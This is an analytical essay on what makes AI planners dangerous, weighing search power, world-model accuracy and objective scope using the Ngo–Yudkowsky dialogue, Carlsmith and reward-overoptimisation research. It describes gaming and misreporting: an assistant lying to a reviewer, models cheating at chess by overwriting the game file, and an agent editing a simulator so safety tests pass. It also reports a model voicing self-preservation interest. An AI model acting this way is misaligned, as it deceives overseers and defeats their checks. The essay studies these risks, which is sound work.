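# Search power, world-model fidelity and objective scope: which makes an AI system dangerous, and which can be limited?

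## What are the three parts of a system that chooses by predicted outcomes?

Some AI systems consider possible plans, predict the outcome of each, score those outcomes and choose the plan with the highest score. Satellite navigation systems choose routes this way, and chess programs choose moves. Newer systems that write software or do office work for hours at a time seem to do some of this too, though it is harder to tell how much.

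Much of the concern about advanced AI has been about systems that choose plans by their predicted outcomes. This procedure has no built-in preference for honest or modest plans. If the plan with the best predicted result misleads somebody, or collects money and computing power along the way, the system still selects it. How likely that is depends on how many plans the system considers, how accurately it predicts their results, and how much of the world and the future its scoring covers. People often conflate these three quantities when they argue about dangerous AI.

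### The formula and its terms

In September 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo held a long written conversation about how hard it is to make AI safe. Yudkowsky wanted to describe the thing he considered dangerous without leaning on his usual word for it, "consequentialism", which people kept taking too narrowly. In the published dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, one of his substitutes was a search for states to feed into an "input-result function" and then into a "result-scoring function". Write *a* for a candidate plan (an action or a sequence of actions), *M* for the world model that predicts what would follow from it, and *U* for the objective that scores the prediction. Then the description becomes:

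> from the candidate plans *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, choose the *a* with the highest *U*(*M*(*a*))

Most predictions are uncertain, so *M*(*a*) is usually a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, and *U*(*M*(*a*)) is their average score, weighted by probability.

A system can count as choosing by predicted outcomes without having three separate components. In Yudkowsky's example, when a cat fails to catch a mouse, small parts of its brain change and its next pounce is better, although the cat may never have compared two pounces. The search happened earlier, and the brain stores its result as habit. The machine-learning equivalent is amortised search, in which training does the searching and stores the results in the network, so that little search remains at run time. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly counts a system as a planner if it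 does something close enough to modelling and selecting that one can predict its behaviour on that basis.

*Search power* is how many candidate plans a system effectively considers, and how far it can select among them. Plans can count as considered even if the system never scores them individually, since a good algorithm can rule out thousands at once. One way to measure search power exactly is to draw plans at random from whatever source the system starts from, and count how many draws it takes on average to find one that scores as well as the plan the system chose. If one draw in a thousand does as well, the effective *n* is 1,000, whether the system scored a thousand plans, pruned most of them or had the answer stored from training. The score is the system's own, *U*(*M*(*a*)), so a system with a bad world model can still have great search power, though the plans it selects may not work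 as predicted. The number also depends on the source of the draws, so comparisons between systems that start from different sources can be misleading.

Some systems have a setting for search power. In 2021 Yudkowsky contrasted MuZero, a game-playing program that operators can set to search deeper, with the language model GPT-3, which had no such setting. Best-of-*n* is a crude way to add one to any text generator. It draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

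*World-model fidelity* is how closely *M*(*a*) matches what would happen if someone carried out *a*. It has to cover the plans the system rejects as well as the one it picks, because a wrong prediction about a good plan can be enough to make the system reject it. Fidelity isn't really a single number, because a model can predict one subject exactly and leave out another entirely. For example, Carlsmith points out that the models in AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, cover nothing beyond the board. The subject that matters most in what follows is how people would react to a plan.

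*Objective scope* is how much *U* covers. It has three parts: the horizon, or length of time over which consequences count; how much of the world counts; and whether the objective can be fully satisfied. An objective that counts only immediate or very near consequences is myopic. The nearest earlier definition is in the Alignment Forum entry *task goal*, which reserves "task" for goals that a system can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region, a limited time and limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task in this sense, because every further paperclip, anywhere and at any time, improves the score. A companion entry, *task agi*, contrasts systems that work on such tasks with a "Sovereign", a system that pursues long-term aims and would presumably improve itself as far as it could.

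Unless *U* penalizes effort, a limit on effort restricts the search or the available plans and doesn't change the objective. So effort is not part of scope as defined here.

An objective limited to a small part of the world does not necessarily have a satisfaction point. The *task goal* entry uses Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill one cauldron and it keeps adding water until the workshop floods. Carlsmith, in an essay from his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, mentions an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI with the job of making a single paperclip takes over the world to be extra sure that it has made one. A system that averages over uncertain outcomes has this incentive because a 99.99% chance of success scores higher than a 99.9% chance. An objective therefore has a real satisfaction point only if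 *U* stops rising at some level of confidence as well as at some number of paperclips.

### Four systems and a safety report

Quite different machines fit the formula.

| System | Search power | World-model fidelity | Objective scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Very high: in effect it compares every sensible route | Good on roads and typical traffic, blank on nearly everything else | One journey, over on arrival |
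| Chess engine | Very high: millions of positions for one move | Exact on the rules, approximate on who will win from a given position | One game, over at checkmate |
| Theorem prover | High: a vast number of possible proof steps | Exact: each step has a result that a computer can check | One statement, over when the checker accepts a proof |
| Agent that runs a company | Moderate: fewer plans, but each one long | Uneven: it must predict customers, staff, rivals and courts | Years, many markets, and more profit is always better |

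The chess engine and the theorem prover have very accurate models of very narrow domains. A chess engine that cannot search to the end of the game has to estimate who is winning. This estimate is part of *M*, even though it is a score and so looks like part of the objective, because it is a prediction about whether the engine will achieve its objective of winning.

The company agent differs from the others in every column. In the 2021 dialogue, Ngo said that running a company takes motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods, while mathematics is closer to pattern recognition. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is also full of goals, but agreed that a superhuman prover of formal theorems might be much easier to build without the dangerous traits. He considered science more dangerous than mathematics because it requires the AI to model the real world. They disagreed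 mainly about how far skill at one of these jobs brings skill at the others. Carlsmith gives "help this company grow over the next five years" as an example of a realistic time horizon, and doubts that an AI with an unlimited horizon would have much commercial use.

A smaller case is more useful for thinking with. A company gives an AI assistant the job of getting a safety report approved by a human reviewer by Friday. The assistant can read the company's files and send email. Its candidate plans might include:

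- fixing the faults that the report describes, then submitting it;
- submitting it now, with a plain account of the faults;
- moving the worst test result to an appendix that the reviewer seldom opens;
- telling the reviewer, falsely, that a senior colleague has already checked the figures.

*M* supplies a chance of approval for each plan. *U* is 1 if the approval arrives by Friday and 0 if it does not.

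From here on, deception means causing someone to hold a false belief because that belief raises the score. The last plan on the list is deception. The appendix plan is less clear-cut, but it counts as deception if it works by leaving the reviewer with the impression that the tests went well. A plan to obtain administrator rights over the approval system would be resource acquisition, which means gaining money, computing power, access or influence because it helps with some further objective. Search power determines whether plans like these are among the candidates, and fidelity determines whether the assistant correctly predicts how the reviewer would respond to them. The scope is about as narrow as a working objective can have, since the assistant needs only one signature by the end of the week.

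In the dialogue, Ngo asked why a planning system could not simply propose plans without steering toward anything. He guessed the objection would be that a system trained on people's feedback about its plans may learn to make plans that get good feedback instead of good plans. Yudkowsky restated this objection by saying that a system that selects plans for the consequence of humans pressing "approve" is still selecting for a consequence. His own objection was that the problem remains even if training avoids this and the system produces exactly the plans people asked for. Those plans still lead to high-scoring outcomes when somebody follows them, so he thought steering toward outcomes was part of making such plans, whatever kind of system makes them.

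### Scope, correctness, permission and execution

A narrow objective can still be wrong. An objective is correct when a high score goes with what people want, and in practice *U* is nearly always a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training the coin lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end of the level anyway. It had learned the wrong objective, but one that covered only one level of one game. The same paper imagines an AI that sets out to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases and does so by eliminating all life. That objective is also wrong, but its scope is enormous. The assistant's objective is narrow and wrong, like the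 coin agent's, because approval is a proxy for a sound report and the proxy fails whenever the reviewer signs a bad one.

Permissions limit what an AI can do without changing its objective, *U*. Carlsmith calls shaping what an AI is able to do option control, and distinguishes it from motivation control, which shapes what the AI is trying to do. If the company takes away the assistant's email, some plans become unavailable and others become less likely to work, but *U* stays the same. Similarly, a $100 spending limit doesn't shorten a five-year objective. The distinction can blur because a rule can be either a permission or part of the objective. A filter that blocks messages to the reviewer is a permission. If *U* itself deducts points for sending one, the rule is part of the objective. Carlsmith would call it an inhibition, and it changes what the objective penalises but not how far the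 objective reaches.

Nate Soares, who moderated the dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, suggested on behalf of readers that a system that only describes plans differs from one that executes them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the first was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the second. He argued that if an AI designs molecular machines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email. Ngo drew the distinction more carefully by proposing a planner that solves problems only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky conceded that such a system, if anyone could build it, would be noticeably less dangerous, but still dangerous.

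In the formula, execution happens after the choice, so it doesn't change any of the three quantities. Systems that only give advice can have different objectives. One might score a plan by what would happen if someone followed it, and another by whether the reader will like it. Neither can carry out the plan itself, but an accurate model of the reader directly helps the second. Some systems write plans without choosing them by their predicted outcomes. Carlsmith counts a system that can only answer questions as a possible planner, but excludes a language model that continues the prompt "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:", as long as it is not picking its words for their effects.

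### Carlsmith's conditions and other divisions

The closest published match to this three-part division is in the 2025 essay, where Carlsmith sorts the prerequisites for an AI "going rogue" into agency, motivation and incentives. He uses "going rogue" to mean an AI seeking power in ways that nobody intended.

| Prerequisite | Condition | Matching part |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The AI can search over plans, choose by some criterion and execute | The whole formula at once |
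| Agency | Planning drives the behaviour in question | None: this settles whether the formula applies |
| Agency | The AI sticks to its plan long enough to complete it | None |
| Agency | The search includes a rogue plan, and the AI can recognise what power would be good for | Search power and fidelity together |
| Motivation | The AI cares at least a little about outcomes in the world | None: *U* scores outcomes by definition |
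| Motivation | The horizon leaves time to gain power and then use it | Scope, but only the horizon |
| Incentive | Going rogue looks better to the AI than its best alternative | None: this compares two values of *U*(*M*(*a*)) |

The two divisions differ most in the fourth row. Carlsmith treats the presence of a rogue plan among the candidates as one condition, but a plan can be missing either because the search was too small to reach it or because the world model didn't predict that power would help. In a footnote, he draws a different distinction, between an AI that fails to consider a rogue plan it would have rejected anyway and one that overlooks a plan it would have preferred, like a guiltless sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour. He is more worried about relying on the second case, since safety then depends on a superintelligent system continuing to make mistakes.

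The incentive prerequisites take up most of the essay. Carlsmith compares the AI's best rogue plan with its best ordinary one by way of four attitudes: satisfaction with the ordinary plan (*S*), ambition for what success would bring (*A*), inhibition about the steps needed to get there (*I*) and aversion to trying and failing (*F*). He does not assume that an AI strictly weighs values by probabilities, but if it does, and *p* is its estimate of the chance of success, it goes rogue when

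> *p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

His example is an employee who could hack the payroll for about $10 million and then live on the run, with even odds of getting away with it. At *p* = ½ the condition becomes *A* − *I* − *F* > 2*S*. The money, minus her dislike of lying and stealing and her dread of getting caught, must be worth more than twice what she gets from keeping her job. Search power, fidelity and scope all affect whether this condition holds, but none is a term in it. The true odds depend on her surroundings, specifically on security and the strength of everyone else, but she acts on her estimate of the odds, which comes from her world model.

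Carlsmith's earlier report used three different properties. Advanced capability meant outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning meant using a model of the world to make and carry out plans that serve some objective. Strategic awareness meant that the model represents fairly accurately the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Agentic planning is roughly the formula, and strategic awareness is world-model fidelity about power. Advanced capability matches no single part, since strong search, good predictions or both could produce it. None of the three properties covers objective scope. In 2021 Carlsmith expressly declined to assume that a planner's objectives are long-term, and he made the time horizon a separate condition only in the later essay.

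Other writers divide the subject differently. The physicist Anthony Aguirre considers the risk greatest when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness to be dangerous, so removing any one of them would deal with most of the risk of losing control. Their "intelligence" includes both search and prediction. Their "goal-directedness" means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program meets this definition because it prefers winning to losing. The definition alone doesn't distinguish a preference that ends with the game from one that continues indefinitely.

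## What does a system find when it considers more candidate plans?

Suppose the assistant that has to get a safety report approved by Friday draws its candidate plans at random, and one plan in 1,000 tells the reviewer a lie that the reviewer is certain to believe. If the assistant draws 16 plans, the chance that at least one includes the lie is about 1.6%. If it draws 1,000, the chance is about 63%. No honest plan makes approval certain, so the assistant chooses a plan with the lie whenever it draws one. Only the number of plans differs between the two cases, since the assistant's objective and predictions stay the same.

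More search also finds better plans that deserve their high scores, which is why people pay for it. Whether the top-scoring plan is good or merely overrated depends on how rare each kind is and on what errors the scoring makes.

### Bits and divergence

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring a system by the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it reached. The measure, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. An outcome in the best millionth counts as about 20 bits, and one in the best trillionth as about 40. Effective *n*, defined earlier, is the same idea before the logarithm, so an effective *n* of 1,000 is about 10 bits.

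The main version of Yudkowsky's measure counts outcomes that really happened, so a system that searches hard with a poor world model gets few bits. He also suggested a version for plans, but it assumes the measurer knows the plans' real consequences. Effective *n* uses the system's own score instead.

Readers objected that the count in bits ignores effort. One commenter complained that it leaves out the number of trials and mostly reflects the size of the problem. Under a later post, *how to measure optimisation power*, a reader replied that the measure already accounts for effort, since an AI that calculates forever and achieves nothing scores zero. That is true, but two systems that reach the same outcome get the same number of bits even if one used a million times more computing. This is arguably a good feature for judging danger, since a dangerous plan is no safer because it took little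 computing to find.

Researchers who work on language models usually measure selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the distribution of answers after selection, *P*, with the distribution before it, *Q*:

> KL = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

It is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-*n* the calculation is short. Replace each answer's score with its percentile *u*, between 0 and 1. One random draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the highest of *n* draws has probability density *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln *u* under that density is −1/*n*, so the divergence is

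> ln *n* + (*n* − 1)(−1/*n*) = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8. For *n* = 1,000 it is about 5.9, and reaching 10 takes 60,000 draws. Each doubling of *n* adds less than 0.7. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of 16 answers averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages about 3.2. Going from 1.8 to 3.2 standard deviations therefore takes more than 60 times as many additional answers as reaching 1.8 did.

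Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-*n* nearly always returns the better answer after a few draws, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7, however large *n* gets. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice in *n* draws.

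Sampling complete plans and keeping the best is a slow way to find rare, high-scoring ones. In practice, it won't find a plan that turns up once in a trillion draws. A search that builds plans step by step and drops bad beginnings early might find such a plan, as might a training process that rewards partial successes.

### Why selection finds errors

A proxy score is the sum *V* + *X*, where *V* is the real quality of a plan and *X* is the error in the score. A plan can score well because *V* is high or because *X* is, so choosing the highest score selects for both. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to overestimate what the item is worth.

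In the mildest case, more search still finds better plans, but on average they are not as good as their scores suggest. Suppose that *V* and *X* are independent and follow normal curves with the same spread. A plan that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average.

Real quality can fall as the score rises only if the scoring goes wrong specifically among the high scores. This could happen with answer length. If longer answers were usually better in a scoring model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Answers of ordinary length don't reveal the mistake, but a search for the highest score selects the very long ones.

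Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers put a reward model (a network that scores answers) with 6 billion parameters in the place of the human. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and its verdicts served as training data for smaller proxy reward models. The researchers then selected answers by the proxy's score and checked what the gold model made of them. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* it followed

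> *R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √KL

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast errors offset that gain. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if quality peaked at *n* = 16, the selected answers would be no better than a single random one by about *n* = 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to *n* = 60,000.

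Larger proxies and more comparison data gave higher peaks and weaker declines. A larger model writing the answers did not exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one did. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model toward high scores, also produced a rise and fall, but with far more divergence, so divergence is a poor way to compare search power between methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found much the same curve in training methods that have no separate reward model.

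Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their models were too weak to do.

### Rare, large errors

The harm from errors depends on how often very large ones occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls an error heavy-tailed if its probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as its size grows, and light-tailed otherwise. The paper then considers what happens when a system accepts any plan that scores above a threshold and the threshold rises without limit.

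If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of real quality, and very high quality is much rarer than very large errors, the average quality of the accepted plans falls back to the average of all plans as the system considers more of them. This happens because a huge score is almost always due to one huge error, so selection mostly finds errors rather than better plans. If the errors are independent and their tail is light enough, average quality rises without limit, as long as quality has no ceiling. The lie in the opening example behaves like a heavy-tailed error because it is rare but outscores every honest plan when it appears.

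Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, even when they searched directly for high-scoring text. This is somewhat reassuring about those two models, but it is weaker evidence about an agent acting in the world, where heavy tails are common. The independence assumption also probably fails in practice. In this theoretical model, raising the threshold can at worst make selection useless. Selected plans would be worse than random ones only if high scores went together with low quality.

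### Best-of-*n* since 2025

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound on how far best-of-*n* falls short of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

> shortfall ≤ *C*/*n* + ε√*n*

*C* is large when the model seldom produces good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. The first term shrinks as *n* grows because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because the search reaches stranger answers, on which the reward model is less reliable. With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at *n* = 100. At *n* = 10,000 the second term is 1, which is the whole scale. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues constructed problems in which best-of-*n* gets worse at this rate.

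In their experiments, the results depended a lot on the reward model. They ran best-of-*n* with 8,192 answers per question from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with Phi-3-Mini's answers without selection.

| Reward model | Parameters | School maths (GSM8K) | Advanced maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +3.3 |
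| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +21.7 |

Seven of the eight results are gains, although the +3.3 is within the margin of error. So even a very large number of candidates often helps if the scorer is decent. The table can't show whether fewer candidates would have helped more.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, real quality has at most one turning point as *n* grows. It may rise and then fall, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, so their main theorem is weaker than its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". In one test, they made the proxy wrong only about its top-scoring 5% of answers. From about *n* = 50, a well-tuned rule that didn't always take the top score did roughly 10% better than best-of-*n*. Huang and colleagues and *From Curiosity to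 Caution* (2026) also describe selection rules that are more pessimistic about uncertain scores. On school maths, these rules kept improving with more draws where ordinary best-of-*n* declined. Part of the damage therefore comes from always trusting the highest score, which a system can avoid without considering fewer candidates.

A better scorer helps too, but it is expensive. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the real improvement that selection can bring, roughly proportional to

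> √min(ln *M*, KL)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once the divergence passes roughly ln *M*, more search cannot raise the ceiling. More data can, but to double it one has to raise *M* to the fourth power. The researchers repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best real quality that best-of-*n* reached grew about as predicted, although for the smallest proxy a plain ln *M* fitted almost as well as its square root.

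### The strongest possible search

All of these experiments involve modest amounts of selection. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that finds the policy with the highest expected proxy score. They prove that, for the result to stay above a safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what people want. *D* grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and *p* is a capable agent's chance of bringing about the specific outcome it can most reliably achieve. In a complicated world almost any specific outcome is unlikely to be attainable, so *p* is tiny and the required information is enormous.

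Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would be harmless, since it would struggle to get any code change accepted. They also prove that some intermediate amount of optimisation, with a suitable proxy, does better than acting at random.

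The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another. Real preferences aren't like that, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second version of the theorem lets values agree within groups of similar outcomes, but still treats the groups as independent. The agent in the theorem also has both perfect search and a perfect model of how its environment will respond, so the result cannot show which of the two causes the harm.

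### Turner's argument about graders

Many proposals for safe AI have one part that suggests plans and another, the grader, that scores them. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that this design is itself the problem, because no grader scores every plan correctly. If the candidates include everything an AI could do over many years, some bad plans will get enormous scores by mistake. A system that picks the highest-scoring of all these plans is in effect searching for those mistakes, and it will probably find a bad plan that scores higher than every good one.

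In one of Turner's examples, the grader is a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. One of the possible sequences of actions would damage their thinking and make them write down a gigantic number. The AI would choose the same plan even if the grader didn't exist and the AI only predicted what such people would write. Turner expects the same failure from an AI with the simpler goal of moving a single strawberry.

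He illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. The first child wants to do whatever she would rate as hard work, and the second wants to work hard. While they are young, they behave alike. Then the first child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that this biases her ratings, so he studies a little less and spends more time near the gym teacher. The second child has no reason to do this.

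Turner argues that judging a plan stops being easier than inventing one when the plan is designed to fool that particular grader, so a grader may not keep up as both parts improve. He also thinks that settling for any plan that scores well enough may not solve the problem, because a random plan above a high threshold may still be one the grader has overrated. Kwa and colleagues' results suggest that he is right when the grader's errors are heavy-tailed, but that when they are light-tailed and independent, even an extreme threshold selects good plans. The argument therefore requires errors large and common enough for overrated plans to outscore the best honest ones.

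The range of plans a system can consider also matters. A theorem prover has a nearly perfect checker, so more search mostly finds more theorems, unless its candidate plans include ways of tampering with the checker.

It also isn't obvious that what the second child wants makes him safe. He too has to judge plans, and if he compared every possible plan, he would select for errors in his judgment. Turner answers that the second child doesn't search for plans he would rate highly. He looks for ways to work hard, and seldom comes across plans that exploit his judgment. This is plausible, but it means the child's safety comes partly from how few plans he considers and where they come from. Turner similarly says that a person choosing between three research directions may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood, but is unlikely to die as a result.

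### Models that reason for longer

Recent language models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which may amount to more search. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a strong chess engine and let them use the computer that ran the game. Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek's R1, often tried to cheat without being prompted to, for example by overwriting the file that held the position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not trained to reason at length, tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. This fits the idea that more deliberation finds more exploits, since no honest plan was likely to win. But the two groups of models also differed in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

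Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, came closer to isolating the effect of more search by varying how long the same model reasoned. On some tasks, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. One question asks how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and adds an irrelevant probability about the apple's variety. Claude models were more likely to be distracted by this detail when they reasoned for longer. In separate tests of safety-related behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer.

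The fall in accuracy looks like the falling half of Gao's curve, but the cause is probably different. The model seems to have abandoned an easy correct answer as it reasoned further. It wasn't using a faulty score to choose among many answers.

The length of a model's reasoning is an imperfect measure of search because the model can also use that reasoning for other things. Huang and colleagues note that extra computing at run time can go into longer chains of thought, into having the model rate or correct its own answers, or into planning and search. A model might use a thousand more words to compare ten new plans, to check the arithmetic of one, or to better predict how a reviewer would react, which is a gain in fidelity. Short reasoning doesn't rule out search either, because amortised search needs almost no visible reasoning.

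A cleaner experiment would keep the model, its predictions and the score fixed, draw 1, 16 or 1,000 plans for tasks like the safety report, and count how many of the chosen plans involve deception. The best-of-*n* studies come close to this design, but they mostly use maths problems and chat questions, which offer little opportunity for deception or gaining access.

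## What changes when its predictions, including those about people, become more accurate?

A plan's score is a prediction, and the plan may fail when the system carries it out. The assistant could lie to the reviewer that a senior colleague has already checked the figures, but this helps only if the reviewer believes it. In this example, the reviewer normally telephones the colleague to confirm, and the colleague will be on a flight on Thursday afternoon. The table compares three versions of the assistant that have the same candidate plans and objective, but whose world models contain different facts about these two people.

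| What the world model contains | Plan chosen | Predicted chance of approval | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers believe what they read | Lie at once | 95% | 20% |
| This reviewer telephones the colleague | Fix the faults | 80% | 80% |
| The colleague is also out of reach on Thursday afternoon | Lie on Thursday afternoon | 95% | 95% |

Each improvement in prediction raises the assistant's real chance of approval but doesn't always make it more honest. The second assistant is honest only because it predicts that the lie will fail. The third finds the one occasion when the lie will succeed, and lies then.

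### Plans that exploit a wrong model

In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict how its environment responds to its actions, then plans or practises using those predictions. *RENEW* (2026) calls model exploitation the central vulnerability of this approach. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) can exploit places where the learned model is wrong and get high predicted scores that don't carry over to reality. This is the winner's curse again, with the error in *M* instead of *U*. For example, if a simulator gets friction slightly wrong, a search through enough ways of walking may find one that works only with the wrong friction.

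When a system's world model is wrong, the system misses the score it predicted. The miss produces data that can correct the model, so a system that learns from experience tends to improve its predictions without correcting a wrong objective. It can then get exactly the score it predicted while people don't get what they wanted.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal, in which the learned model ranks one policy above another when the true order is the opposite. It proves that such a reversal exists unless the learned model ranks all policies in their true order or rates them all the same. The proof assumes that the set of policies includes every small variation on at least one of them. The result is less alarming than the title suggests, because the two policies may differ by a tiny amount. The practical danger depends on whether a search will find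 a large reversal.

Search tends to move toward the model's errors. The model learns from situations that the system's earlier behaviour produced, and searching for better behaviour takes the system into situations the model has seen less of. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) measured this in simulated robots. The model's error grew as the new behaviour moved away from the old, though more slowly when the model had more training data.

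Their remedy was to let the model predict only a few steps ahead, starting from situations the robot had really been in. For a one-legged hopping robot, predicting a single step kept much of the benefit of having a model. The best schedule lengthened the predictions from 1 step to 15 during training. Predictions of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and predictions of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The researchers were surprised to find no sign of exploitation with short predictions. Predicted and real scores agreed closely, and for the other robots the predictions were if anything too low.

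*SAFER* (2026), on planning for self-driving cars, lists further remedies, such as training several models side by side or subtracting points from plans with uncertain results. These remedies keep a system close to what its model covers, so it gives up any better plans outside that range. Some of those plans may be dangerous, so the remedies protect people as well as the system's score, but this protection shrinks as the model covers more.

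### Accuracy and the useful horizon

Poor predictions also limit how far ahead it is worth planning. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the horizon people care about from the horizon a planner uses. With a perfect model, the planner should use the full horizon if it has enough computing power. With a model estimated from limited data, a shorter horizon often gives better results, even when they are judged over the full horizon.

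The reason is overfitting. A planner that counts only immediate rewards takes the action with the highest reward in each situation, whatever it predicts will happen next, so barring ties, only one policy can be optimal. As the horizon grows, the choice depends more on predicted consequences, so different policies are optimal under different world models. In a problem with 10 situations and 2 actions, the number of policies that are optimal under some world model rises from 1 to at least 256, out of a possible 1,024. The planner chooses among these policies using a model with random errors, and the more policies there are, the more likely it is to choose one because of those errors.

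A short horizon has its own cost, since it ignores later consequences that are real. Jiang and colleagues put the two costs into one bound. Write *H* for the full horizon, *h* for the planner's, and *n* for the number of times the system has observed each action in each situation. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, then with high probability

> loss ≤ (*H* − *h*) + 2*h*²√(*L*/2*n*)

where *L* grows with the logarithm of the number of policies in the running. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness and the second is the cost of trusting the model. With *L* fixed at 10, the bound is lowest at *h* = 10 when *n* is 8,000, and at *h* = 20 when *n* is 32,000, so four times the data doubles the useful horizon.

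The bound is far too loose to set a horizon in practice, but the experiments show the same pattern. In 1,000 randomly generated problems with a full horizon of about 100 steps, the best planning horizon was much shorter on average, and it grew with the amount of data in nearly every problem. More search can also lengthen the useful horizon. In one benchmark where the model was exact but the planner could only sample it, the best planning depth increased as the number of simulated runs went from 5,000 to 100,000.

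*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a rule for when large reversals are impossible. Let δ be the largest error that the model makes in the probability of any result of a single action. No pair of policies can be more than ε points apart in one direction according to the model, and more than ε apart in the other direction in reality, as long as

> *h* < √(ε/δ)

With δ = 0.001, a horizon of 10 steps rules out reversals of more than 0.1 points, out of a possible 10. A horizon of 100 steps rules out only those of more than 10 points, out of a possible 100.

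Recent planners still don't look far ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) kept a trained model fixed and changed only how far ahead the planner looked. On each of the four tasks, the best setting was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, results on three of them were 9% to 86% worse than at the usual 6. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little exploitation on the task it examined, probably because its planner looks only a short way ahead and makes a new plan after every step.

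An operator whose system predicts badly has a practical reason to keep its planning short, and better predictions weaken that reason. For example, an agent that runs a company with poor forecasts may earn more by planning one quarter at a time than by planning five years ahead. But an agent that plans only a short way ahead can still have a long-term objective. A chess engine looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how the game will go from there, and the robots that Janner and colleagues trained did much the same in tasks 1,000 steps long.

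### Physical processes, people and the system's own situation

Three kinds of fidelity matter for the safety report:

- *Physical processes*, including software: would a repair make the failed test pass?
- *People*: would the reviewer sign, ask questions or telephone a colleague?
- *The system's own situation*: does the company log the assistant's emails, is this task a test, and will the developers retrain the assistant if something looks wrong?

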